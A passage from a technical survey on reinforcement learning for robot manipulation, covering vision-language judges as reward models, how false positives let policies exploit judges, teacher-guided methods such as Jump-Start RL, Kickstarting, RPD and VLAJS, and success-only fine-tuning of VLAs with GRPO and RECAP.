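Results from one setting may not carry over to another. When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward 8B on their four Meta-World tasks, it did no better than RoboCLIP. One possible reason is that RoboReward trained on videos of real robots, while Meta-World's images are simulated. The tasks were also hard to learn, since success rates peaked at 60% to 80% even with the correct reward.

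### What the camera does not show

Extra cameras help when the gripper blocks one camera's view, but averaging the scores across views can hide a failure that only one camera shows. If five views score 0.9 and a sixth, which shows a gap between the finger and the cube, scores 0.1, the average is still 0.77. In one frame from Ateş and colleagues, the scores differed substantially across the six cameras.

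Force is harder to judge because a camera can't measure it from any angle. A fully inserted plug can look the same as one that is a millimetre short, and a gentle touch can look the same as a hard push. In the BIRD comparison, the videos of care robots often didn't show contact clearly either. Force sensors would provide this information, but a model trained on internet images has not learned to interpret their readings.

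Judges also fail in unfamiliar scenes. Changing the brightness of the images reduced SARM's correct classifications from 35 to 32 out of 36. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLM rewards used without further training handle spatial relations poorly and often do not match task progress. Gumbsch and colleagues found that one judge worked better when the instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because of how the gripper appeared in the image.

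### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a failure that the judge scores as a success, and a false negative is a success that it scores as a failure. Even a low rate of false positives matters when success is rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 1% of 10,000 attempts, and the judge recognises every success but also accepts 2% of failures:

| | Attempts | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
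| Real successes | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 9,900 | 198 |

About two-thirds of the 298 reported successes are false. If the policy succeeded half the time, only 2% of the same judge's reported successes would be false. A judge that seems accurate on a balanced test set can therefore report mostly false successes at the start of training, when the policy rarely succeeds.

Random errors of this kind slow learning without changing its direction. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate, $q$ the share of successes that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts. The expected reward for an attempt is

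$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r] = p\,q + (1-p)\,f = f + (q - f)\,p$$

If $q$ and $f$ are the same for every policy and $q$ is larger than $f$, the reward still rises with the success rate. False negatives lower $q$. With $f$ at 0.02, reducing $q$ from 0.8 to 0.4 roughly halves the increase in reward from a given increase in success rate, so the algorithm needs more attempts to detect an improvement.

In practice, $f$ depends on what the policy does. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of attempts that end with a nut held just above its peg. A policy that always ends this way never succeeds but gets an average reward of 0.6. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time, with $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.02$, gets about 0.25. Training therefore favours the policy that never succeeds. The judge's 2% error rate was measured on attempts in which this failure was rare, so this is another case of error-regret mismatch.

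False negatives can also affect what the policy learns. If the judge rejects every successful placement from the left, the robot may learn to place from the right, which is usually harmless. If the judge rejects every success, the robot has no correct reward to learn from. But false negatives give the policy no reward, so training doesn't make them more common as it does false positives.

Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on a VLM's yes-or-no answers in a Meta-World task where an arm fits a nut onto a peg. The VLM often reported success before the nut was in place. The reward from these answers rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero.

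Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction to the judge before training starts. A second VLM sees examples of the judge's mistakes on 3 to 10 demonstrations and proposes a new instruction, and the method keeps it if it improves the score

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Because the true positive rate has a weight of only 0.01, false positives lower the score far more than false negatives do. But a useless judge that always answers "no" also scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeat the search several times and keep the best result.

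The table shows the effect of the new instruction in a task where an arm moves a can.

| Instruction | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 0% | 31.2% |

The judge now missed nearly a third of successes, yet it trained a better policy than before. This supports the view that false positives do more harm than missed successes do, but the new instruction changed both error rates at once, so the result can't separate their effects. The rates also come from clips of three successful demonstrations cut off at different points, and a policy in training will fail in ways those clips don't show.

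On the Meta-World tasks, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test. Its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction after about 100 attempts. The real-robot experiment covered one task with three training runs.

A designer can also have a person check only the attempts that the judge reports as successful. In the example with 10,000 attempts, the person would watch 298 videos and reject 198 of them. As the policy improves, the judge reports more successes, so the person has more videos to watch. But false positives make up a smaller share of them, and checking a random sample may be enough to notice if the policy has started to exploit the judge.

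## How can a pretrained policy guide a robot that learns from scratch?

A pretrained policy can help a robot find good behaviour because it outputs actions, whereas a judge only scores the robot's attempts. In the methods below, a new policy, the student, learns by reinforcement learning while a fixed pretrained policy, the teacher, influences what the student tries or learns. The student is usually a small, fast network for one task. The teacher can be large and slow, since the robot no longer needs it after training. In some experiments, the student learned faster with a teacher than without one, even though the teacher almost never succeeded at the task.

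### Where the teacher enters

The teacher can control the robot for the first $h$ steps of each episode, after which the student takes over:

$$\pi_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{teacher}} & t \le h \\ \pi_\theta & t > h \end{cases}$$

Its actions can also be mixed in throughout the episode. With $\beta = 0.2$, the teacher chooses about one action in five:

$$\pi = (1-\beta)\,\pi_\theta + \beta\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}$$

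Alternatively, the student chooses every action, and training adds a loss for departing from the teacher:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_k\, D(\pi_{\text{teacher}}, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the two policies' actions differ in the states the student visits, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of this term at update $k$.

A teacher that acts can take the robot to parts of the task that the student would rarely reach. A teacher that enters only through the loss can't do this directly, but it gives the student a training signal on every step. PPO's gradient is zero until the first success, as explained in the second section, but the extra loss has a nonzero gradient, so the student starts to move like the teacher before it has received any reward.

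### Jump-Start RL

A simple way to use a teacher is to copy its network into the student and continue with reinforcement learning. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao et al., 2022) shows how this can fail with algorithms that rely on a value network. The value network starts out random, and training the copied policy on its bad estimates soon destroys the policy's initial skill.

Their method keeps the teacher separate and lets it control the first $h$ steps of each episode. At the start of training, $h$ is almost the length of the episode, so the student only has to learn the last few steps. When the pair's performance passes a threshold, $h$ shrinks and the student takes over earlier. By the end of training, the student does the whole task alone. In the drawer task, the teacher might open the drawer and bring the cube over it, leaving the student to release the cube and close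 the drawer. This is the backward curriculum from the second section, but nobody has to set up the objects partway through the task.

Simple random exploration can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon. Uchendu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method needs only polynomially much if the teacher visits the right states:

$$\sup_{s,h} \frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(\phi(s))}{d_h^{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}(\phi(s))} \le C$$

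The numerator is how often the best policy is in a state at step $h$, the denominator is how often the teacher is there, and $\phi$ extracts the features of the state that matter. If the best policy always has the plug above the socket at step 80 and the teacher gets it there in one episode out of 50, $C$ is at least 50. The teacher doesn't have to take the right action after reaching that state. For a task with finitely many states, the upper bound on the shortfall in return is proportional to $C/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the amount of data, so doubling $C$ quadruples the data needed for the same bound.

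The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that learned to grasp from camera images and received a reward only for lifting an object. Behaviour cloning on demonstrations produced the teacher, and the QT-Opt algorithm trained the student. In the comparison, QT-Opt had the demonstrations in its replay buffer. AW-Opt combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

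| Method | Any object, 20 demos | Any object, 20,000 demos | Chosen object, 20 demos | Chosen object, 20,000 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19 | 92 | 5 | 48 |
| QT-Opt | 0 | 93 | 29 | 27 |
| AW-Opt | 33 | 93 | 44 | 55 |
| QT-Opt with jump-start | 91 | 95 | 54 | 55 |

The jump-start helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 20,000 demonstrations, exploration was no longer the main obstacle, and the best methods performed almost equally well.

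A second version picked $h$ at random in every episode instead of shrinking it. It learned more slowly at first but finished at about the same level, so reaching useful states seems to matter more than reaching them in a set order. A bad teacher can still do harm. In an example from Uchendu and colleagues, a teacher that stands still in a maze would hold the student back until the curriculum ended.

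### Kickstarting and the cost of a permanent teacher

*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) uses the extra loss instead. Its $D$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities. The student collects all the data, so the teacher guides it in the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. DAgger gets the same benefit by asking an expert about those states. Kickstarting also uses a reward, so the student can become better than the teacher.

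The experiments used 30 game-like tasks in a 3D world, not robots, and scores are scaled so that human performance is 100. The teacher was a small network with a final score of 39.7, and the students were larger networks. The table shows their scores after one billion and ten billion frames.

| Weight on the teacher's loss | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
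| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |

After one billion frames, every student with a teacher was ahead of the student without one by about the same amount. The student with a constant teacher weight then stopped improving near the teacher's level and finished more than ten points below the student without a teacher. Removing the teacher quickly gave the best result, while removing it slowly from a high starting weight was slightly worse than never having a teacher.

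A small calculation shows why. Suppose a peg should go in at position 0, the teacher aims 6 mm to the right, and the student minimises

$$x^2 + \lambda(x-6)^2$$

where the first term is the loss of return from missing by $x$ millimetres. When the student is 50 mm off, both terms push it in the same direction and the teacher helps. Later they conflict, and the student settles at $6\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That is 3 mm from the hole with $\lambda = 1$ and about 0.5 mm with $\lambda = 0.1$. It reaches 0 only when $\lambda$ is 0.

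The right schedule is hard to know in advance. Schmitt and colleagues also trained several students in parallel and let weaker ones copy the loss weight and other settings of stronger ones. This gave a score of 56.9 without a hand-picked schedule. *REPAINT* (2020) adds the same kind of loss to PPO, with a weight that starts large and shrinks to zero.

Kickstarting also helped when rewards were very sparse. In one game the agent had to tag a single opponent in a maze, and they met so rarely that neither a student without a teacher nor a specialist trained only on that game learned to play it. A student with a different teacher for each game did learn it. The skill carried over from the teacher for another game, which had three opponents and more frequent rewards.

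### Refined Policy Distillation

Jülg, Burgard and Walter (2025), in *Refined Policy Distillation*, applied the idea to robots, with a VLA as the teacher and PPO training the student. Their method, RPD, maximises

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\big(\mu_\theta(s_t) - a_t^{\text{VLA}}\big)^2\big]$$

where $\mu_\theta(s_t)$ is the student's average action and $a_t^{\text{VLA}}$ is the teacher's action in the same state. The teacher has to produce an action on every step.

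On six simulated ManiSkill2 tasks with dense rewards, RPD learned faster than plain PPO and often reached a higher success rate. Both methods ended with a success rate of about 80% at picking up a cube, although RPD's teacher, a VLA called Octo, succeeded only 9% of the time. PPO failed at stacking cubes and at rolling a ball to a goal, while RPD partly learned both. The gap widened with sparse rewards, where RPD did better on all six tasks and PPO learned nothing on most of them. These results are averages over five runs.

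Jülg and colleagues describe no schedule for removing the teacher, yet their cube-picking student did far better than its teacher, whereas the kickstarted student with a constant weight finished only slightly ahead of its own. The choice of loss may partly explain the difference. RPD's squared error pulls the student's average action toward the teacher's but leaves PPO free to explore around it. Another version of RPD, whose loss also reduced the randomness of the student's actions, stalled just above the teacher's success rate. The teacher's mistakes may also have been concentrated in a few steps. A VLA that always fails at the end of a task has a success rate of 0%, but most of its actions are still worth copying.

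A test with a moved camera supports this explanation. Octo's success rate at pushing a cube fell from 67% to 0%, and the rate for OpenVLA, a much larger VLA, fell from 27% to 4.5%. Students trained with either model still did better than PPO alone.

A teacher that attempts a task the wrong way can lead the student to behaviour that the success test wrongly accepts. In two further tasks, the arm was supposed to pick up a tool and use it to move a cube. The VLA teachers had not trained on either task, and they moved the cube directly. ManiSkill2's success test checks only where the cube ends up, so it counted some of these attempts as successes. The sparse reward had the same gap, and the student learned to move the cube without the tool. The dense reward did require the tool, so the teacher's actions hindered learning and plain PPO did better.

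### Priors for actions, progress and success

Before VLAs were common teachers, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors*, combined a teacher with two kinds of judge. On a real arm, the parts were as follows:

- GPT-4V wrote a short program from commands such as "move to this position" and "grasp". This program was the policy prior, and a loss pulled the student towards its actions.
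- VIP, a model pretrained on videos, compared the current image with an image of the goal. Its output was the value prior.
- GPT-4V judged from the last image whether the attempt had succeeded. This was the success prior.

The reward was

$$r = 100\,M_R(s) + \gamma M_V(s') - M_V(s)$$

where $M_R$ is 1 for a judged success and 0 otherwise, and $M_V$ is the value prior. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so errors in $M_V$ can slow learning but, under the conditions in the third section, don't change which policy is best. The pull towards the program has no such guarantee, though Ye and colleagues prove a limit on the bias it adds. Their method also mixed in the teacher's actions. On each step it compared the student's action with the program's and carried out the one with the higher estimated value. The robot used the program's actions less and less as training went on.

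After at most an hour of training per task, the student succeeded in 86% of trials across five tasks, with ten trials per task, compared with 22% for the program alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards scored 0%, but that comparison is weak because the robot couldn't measure where the objects were. The reward instead assumed that an object moved with the gripper after a grasp, whether or not the grasp had worked. GPT-4V made no errors on 20 test attempts for four of the tasks, but had a false-positive rate of 25% on the fifth, watering a plant.

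In simulation, the researchers removed one prior at a time. Removing the success prior hurt performance the most, because shaping terms alone cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Without the policy prior, the student struggled with the hardest tasks.

They then made the policy prior worse on purpose. They reduced every component of its actions to −1, 0 or +1, which kept the rough direction but not the size. The student did about as well as before, but needed more time on two harder tasks. Reversing 20% of the teacher's actions did little harm, but the student struggled when they reversed 50%.

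These simulated results depended on more than pretrained models. GPT-4V often failed on the simulator's images, so the main experiments used the true success test. The policy prior came from generated videos, and the network that turned those videos into actions was trained on a million steps per task of ordinary reinforcement learning data, which a designer would not have for a new task.

### VLAJS step by step

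RPD asks a large VLA for an action on every step, which is very slow when episodes are long. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, query the teacher rarely, copy only the direction of its movements and then drop it. Despite the name, the teacher in their method, VLAJS, never controls the robot. One round of training works like this:

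1. The algorithm calculates $\Delta\bar r$, the recent gain in average reward, and sets the number of teacher queries:

$$N_{\text{calls}} = \max\big(N_{\min},\ \lfloor N_{\max}\, e^{-\kappa\,\Delta\bar r} \rfloor\big)$$

2. The student controls the simulated arm for the whole round.
3. On the chosen steps, at most 20% of the total, the VLA receives a camera image and the instruction and outputs a movement.
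4. The algorithm divides that movement into $D$ smaller targets for the following steps. With $D = 10$, a 4 cm movement becomes ten targets of 4 mm. Steps without a target add nothing to the teacher's loss.
5. For each target $y$ and student action $x$, the loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\ell_{\text{dir}}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert + \varepsilon}$$

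6. PPO updates the student with its usual loss plus $\lambda_t$ times this one. The weight $\lambda_t$ shrinks as the reward improves.
7. If the reward has risen steadily over recent rounds and passed a threshold of 3, the algorithm switches the teacher off permanently.

Suppose $N_{\max} = 20$ and $\kappa = 0.5$. The VLA then gets 20 queries while the reward is flat, 12 after a reward gain of 1, and 7 after a gain of 2. The student therefore keeps getting help while it is stuck and gets less as it improves.

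The loss in step 5 covers the arm's translation and rotation separately but leaves out the gripper, so the student learns from the reward when to open and close it. Moroncelli and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after looking at training runs, in which the reward stayed near 2 while the student was stuck. The threshold therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a designer who multiplied every reward by 10 would have to choose a new one. The paper's text applies the threshold to the average reward, while its pseudocode applies it to the gain.

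### Why copy only the direction?

Each movement from a slow teacher covers many of the student's steps. Dividing it evenly gives every step a target of the same size, which is often wrong. For example, the target may be 4 mm to the right when the peg is almost at the hole and the student should slow down to 1 mm per step.

| Student's action | Squared error | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm to the right | 0 | 0 |
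| 1 mm to the right | 9 | 0 |
| 4 mm, at 44° to the target | 9 | 0.28 |
| 4 mm in the opposite direction | 64 | 2 |

Squared error penalises the careful movement at least as much as one that is 44° off course. The cosine loss penalises only errors in direction, so PPO can learn the speed from the reward. This matters more when the student rarely queries the teacher, because squared error would then push the student towards the teacher's speed on only some steps. Ye and colleagues' earlier test with rough directions suggested that little of the benefit of a teacher's actions comes from their size.

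The drawback of ignoring size is that a small, uncertain movement from the VLA counts as much as a large one, unless it is close enough to zero to be skipped. The VLA's direction also has to be right most of the time, because if the VLA heads for the wrong object, the loss trains the robot to do the same.

### Ten times as many steps

In the first experiment, Moroncelli and colleagues made the horizons of four simulated tasks ten times longer. They compared PPO with Sparse RPD, a simpler method than VLAJS, and did not test VLAJS itself. Sparse RPD queries the teacher occasionally throughout training and uses squared error. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, at a fixed training budget and over the whole of training.

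| Method | At the budget | Over all of training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Sparse RPD, teacher with 10% success | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Sparse RPD, teacher with 40% success | 40.3 | 37.6 |

Occasional queries were therefore enough to help with long horizons, but the experiment doesn't show whether copying only directions or switching the teacher off helps. The better teacher also made a large difference. In separate tests with VLAJS, teachers with 10% success still sped up learning, and the researchers concluded that the teacher's success rate wasn't critical. Both findings could be true if a permanent squared-error loss passes on more of a teacher's faults than a brief directional one.

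### Simplified rewards

The second experiment did test VLAJS. The researchers replaced detailed rewards with simpler ones, such as a reward only for picking up the object. They compared PPO, VLAJS and a version of VLAJS that uses squared error instead of the cosine loss, running each six times. Their overall figures cover nine versions of the tasks, three of which kept the original rewards. The table averages the published results for each task separately for those three and for the six with simpler rewards. It shows success rates in per cent, measured at a training budget that differs between tasks.

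| Rewards | PPO | Squared-error version | VLAJS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (3 versions) | 73.0 | 48.8 | 70.4 |
| Simplified (6 versions) | 14.9 | 28.6 | 81.9 |
| All nine | 34.2 | 35.3 | 78.1 |

VLAJS had an overall advantage only with the simplified rewards. With the original rewards, it was no better than PPO on average and trailed it on two of the three tasks. When lifting a peg upright, VLAJS reached 80.3% and PPO 84.8%. When picking and placing a cube, VLAJS reached 39.1%, PPO 45.4%, and the squared-error version 86.7%. A teacher seems to add little when the reward already guides the student well.

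The choice of budget also makes the gap look larger. Averaged over all of training, success was 61.8% for PPO, 59.3% for the squared-error version and 78.4% for VLAJS. On one cube-picking task with a simplified reward, PPO had 0% success at the budget but 59.6% over the whole of training, so it must have learned the task later, and VLAJS mainly saved time. On the simplified pick-and-place task, VLAJS did more than save time, because neither of the other methods ever succeeded.

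Results varied a lot between runs. VLAJS averaged 65.9% on the simplified pick-and-place task and 63.3% on the hardest peg-lifting task, and both 95% confidence intervals run from 0 to 100%. The result is more certain for the simplified cube-picking task, where VLAJS reached 95.1% with an interval from 92.3% to 100%. On cube pushing, which the VLA had not trained on, VLAJS reached 94.4%, compared with 49.1% for PPO.

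### Trials on a real arm

Moroncelli and colleagues then ran the students on a real arm without further training. An object detector supplied the positions that the simulator had provided. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials per task.

| Policy | Lifting a cube | Pick and place | Turning a peg upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| The VLA teacher | 47 | 40 | – |
| VLAJS student | 70 | 80 | 20 |

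The difference in lifting could be chance with so few trials. (The teacher's 47% is also impossible with exactly 20 trials.) The difference in pick and place is harder to attribute to chance. The students kept working when a person's hand entered the scene, while the VLA failed. However, their inputs differed, since the student got the object's position from a detector and the VLA had to interpret the whole image.

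The real-arm trials did not include a PPO student trained without a teacher, so they show that the trained policies can transfer, but not that the teacher improved the transfer. Success rates can also drop sharply in transfer. The peg task succeeded 20% of the time on the real arm, compared with more than 80% in the easier simulated versions.

### What the teacher requires

The teachers in these experiments had been fine-tuned after pretraining. Octo and OpenVLA had a success rate of zero on all eight simulated tasks until Jülg and colleagues fine-tuned them on the simulator, using demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents that could already do the tasks. Moroncelli and colleagues write that current VLAs often need expensive fine-tuning for each environment. For a new task, someone would first have to produce suitable demonstrations, which removes part of the reason for using a teacher.

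Large teachers are also slow. Jülg and colleagues ran eight copies of OpenVLA on four high-end graphics processors, and it was still much slower than Octo on one cheaper processor, so they could run only some of their experiments with it. VLAJS reduces the number of queries, but whether it saves time overall depends on how long a query takes compared with simulating more attempts.

The VLAJS student also received exact object positions during training, while only the teacher worked from images. A student trained on images would have to learn visual perception as well as control. All the tasks were short tabletop tasks, and the researchers expect that multi-stage tasks might need additions such as memory or a hierarchy of policies. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) is later work on the same problem of learning from an imperfect teacher.

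### When the reward rises for the wrong reason

The switch-off rule in VLAJS depends only on the training reward, so it cannot distinguish real progress from reward hacking. This follows from how the rule works, though the experiments did not test it. For example, the reward from the third section gives 0.5 for every step with the cube near the target. If the arm learns to hover there for eight steps instead of four, its reward rises from 2 to 4. Because the reward has improved and passed the threshold, the algorithm permanently drops the teacher, even though the teacher's movements might have led to the cube being placed. From then on, the student learns only from the faulty reward.

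Even in successful runs, the return fell temporarily after the teacher switched off, while the success rate held steady or rose.

A designer with a reliable success test could base the rule on that instead, much as Jump-Start RL can use the success rate to decide when to shorten the teacher's turn. The tool tasks show that the success test needs checking too. Moroncelli and colleagues suggest using uncertainty or advantage estimates to decide when the student needs the teacher, but advantage estimates would have the same weakness because the algorithm calculates them from the same reward.

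## How is a pretrained policy improved when only success is rewarded?

A pretrained policy that completes a task in some attempts can learn from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the robot doesn't have to find its first success by luck, the designer can leave out rewards for distance or progress. In simulation, this kind of training has raised average success rates from below 50% to above 95%. The training does little for a policy that almost never succeeds, and the reward reflects only the outcome of an attempt.

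### Learning from mixed groups

Several of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. GRPO has no value network. The robot attempts the task several times from the same starting state, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so GRPO has the same credit-assignment problem as the simplest policy-gradient method.

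If all eight attempts end the same way, every advantage is 0 and the group teaches the policy nothing. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The last column of the table shows the average number of attempts needed to collect 64 mixed groups. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) uses 64 groups of eight for each update.

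| Success rate | Mixed groups | Attempts per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | never enough |
| 1% | 8% | 6,600 |
| 10% | 57% | 900 |
| 50% | 99% | 516 |
| 99% | 8% | 6,600 |

A policy that succeeds 1% of the time can still learn, but each update takes about 13 times as many attempts as it would at a 50% success rate. Learning also slows near 100%, when there is little left to improve.

The average success rate can be misleading because the attempts in a group share a scene. If a policy always succeeds in half of the scenes and always fails in the other half, its average is 50%, but no group contains both successes and failures.

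### SimpleVLA-RL

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, applied GRPO to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA based on OpenVLA. One round of training works like this:

1. The simulator starts eight copies of the same scene.
2. In each copy, the VLA draws its actions at random from its own probabilities. A temperature setting of 1.6 flattens these probabilities, so unlikely actions come up more often.
3. The simulator checks each attempt and gives it 1 or 0.
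4. The algorithm discards groups with eight successes or eight failures and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups.
5. It updates the VLA with a looser version of PPO's limit. For a good action that starts at a probability of 10%, the limit is 12.8% instead of the usual 12%.

Raising the temperature, discarding uniform groups and loosening the limit each improved results by 10% to 15% on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks.

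The table gives average success rates in per cent, before and after reinforcement learning. LIBERO has one arm and RoboTwin has two.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | With SimpleVLA-RL |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 500 demonstrations per set of ten tasks | 91.0 | 99.1 |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9 | 96.9 |
| RoboTwin 1.0 | 39.8 | 70.4 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 38.3 | 68.8 |

With one demonstration per task, the VLA outperformed one that had imitated all the demonstrations. The gain was largest on LIBERO-Long, where success rose from 17.3% to 91.7%. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a separate training system that also uses GRPO, raised the same kind of VLA from 42.1% to 98.1% on a larger selection of LIBERO tasks, so the result doesn't depend on one team's code.

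Li and colleagues also trained on nine tasks and tested on a tenth. Further imitation learning on the nine tasks often reduced success on the tenth to zero. Reinforcement learning on the same nine tasks improved success on the tenth, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%.

### Weak starting policies

Li and colleagues tested how much the starting policy matters by training it on different numbers of demonstrations for five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

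| Demonstrations per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.2 | 50.4 |

Without task demonstrations, the VLA never succeeded and so never improved, even though it had already been trained on a large collection of robot data. Results on individual tasks roughly fit the arithmetic. For picking up two bottles, 100 demonstrations gave a starting success rate of 1.2%. At that rate, about 9% of groups would contain both successes and failures, and the final success rate was only 4.3%. With 1,000 demonstrations, the starting rate was 29.7%, about 94% of groups would be mixed, and the policy reached 68.3%. The group percentages are approximate because Li and colleagues measured success without the random sampling they used in training.

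The starting success rate doesn't fully explain the final one. Success rose from 17.3% to above 90% on LIBERO-Long, but only from 17.1% to 39.6% on the RoboTwin 2.0 task of placing a phone on a stand. RoboTwin 2.0 varies the clutter, lighting and table height, so a policy may succeed reliably in some scenes and never in others.

### FetchMan

A similar puzzle arose with a humanoid robot in *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used only simulated data to train a policy to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The policy is smaller than a VLA, and its single-object version takes no instruction. It first imitated a scripted controller in up to 150,000 simulated houses and other indoor scenes.

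Imitation success rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, but was still 67% with 150,000. The researchers attribute this plateau to hidden information. The demonstration script tracks its progress through fixed phases, such as reaching, descending and closing the gripper. The policy receives only the current camera images and joint positions, so it has to infer when to switch from walking to grasping. DAgger wouldn't fix this, because the script's corrections would also depend on the phase, which the policy can't observe.

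The researchers then used a version of GRPO with groups of eight attempts and a reward of 1 for lifting the bowl. Failed attempts run until the time limit, so they have more steps than successful ones. The algorithm divides each attempt's loss by its number of steps so that failures don't dominate the update. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| | Grasp only, simulated | Whole task, simulated | Whole task, real robot |
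|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 75 | 67 | 56.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 79 | 83 | 73.3 |

The improvement came mostly from the transition from walking to grasping. The imitating policy tended to reach for the bowl from too far away, but after further training it walked closer first. The simulated figures are probably a little high because Rayyan and colleagues used the same 100 scenes to choose the best saved policy and to evaluate it. With 30 trials per policy, the difference on the real robot could be due to chance.

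When they started from the policy with 40% success, the same training never raised it above 42%. They attribute this to the number of groups in which every attempt failed. But if every scene had a 40% success rate, 98% of groups would be mixed, so their explanation holds only if success was concentrated in certain scenes. A second policy, which had imitated 350,000 demonstrations with many kinds of object, also started at 40% and reached 62%. It had twice as many groups per update, and its more varied data may have given it a chance of success in more scenes. Before starting GRPO, a designer could run the policy several times in each of a few hundred scenes and count the mixed groups.

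### RECAP

Restarting eight attempts from an identical state is easy in a simulator and impractical with a real shirt. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, therefore compare actions with a prediction instead of with other attempts. Their method, RECAP, improves a VLA on physical robots as follows:

1. The VLA attempts the task. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes control to correct mistakes.
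2. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A value network learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty $-C_{\text{fail}}$ at a failed one, so for successful attempts the return is minus the number of steps left.
4. The algorithm calculates the advantage of each recorded sequence of actions, using the value network's predictions before and after it. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the sequence gets the label "positive", and otherwise "negative". Corrections by the expert always count as positive.
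5. The VLA trains by imitation on all the recordings, with the label as an extra text input.
6. When the robot works, the input is always "positive", so the VLA produces the kind of action that it has learned to associate with that label.

Suppose the network predicts 100 steps to go, and 20 steps later it predicts 70. The robot is 10 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the advantage is $-20 - 70 + 100 = +10$. If the later prediction is 90, the advantage is −10. A single success-or-failure label at the end of an attempt can therefore lead to positive labels for good grasps and negative labels for fumbles, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

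Counting the remaining steps also avoids the main fault of progress labels based on elapsed time. In the earlier shirt example, the same flat shirt got two different elapsed-time labels, but folding it took another 40 seconds in both cases, so its remaining-step label would be the same.

The failure penalty has to be large. Otherwise a quick failure could score better than a slow success, as in the third section's example, where the robot is penalized for each step and the cube is knocked off the table.

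### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on making espresso, assembling cardboard boxes and folding laundry. These tasks take 5 to 15 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 seconds for most HIL-SERL episodes. Compared with the same VLA after ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

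Four robots practised folding T-shirts without corrections, collecting 300 attempts in each of two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round.

In another test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing up. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the original policy fail. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

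Training the VLA with PPO on the same laundry recordings worked much worse than training it with RECAP. This is a limited test of PPO, because PPO normally learns from the latest policy's own attempts, and these recordings came from demonstrations, experts and older policies. PPO was also stable only with very small updates. Still, the result shows that RECAP can make better use of mixed recordings, which are what teams with real robots usually have.

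RECAP has no special exploration method. New behaviour comes from randomness in the VLA's actions and from the expert's corrections, so if neither produces a better way to fold a sleeve, the value network has no better example to label as positive.

### Probe, Learn, Distill

Training a whole VLA takes a lot of memory and computation. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin et al., 2025) instead trains a small network that corrects the VLA's actions. The method has three stages and is called Probe, Learn, Distill (PLD).

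In the first stage, the VLA doesn't change. It attempts each task until it has produced a set of successes, 50 per task in the main comparison, and these go into a buffer. The small network then receives the VLA's action $a_b$ and adds a correction:

$$\bar a = a_b + a_\delta, \qquad |a_\delta| \le \xi$$

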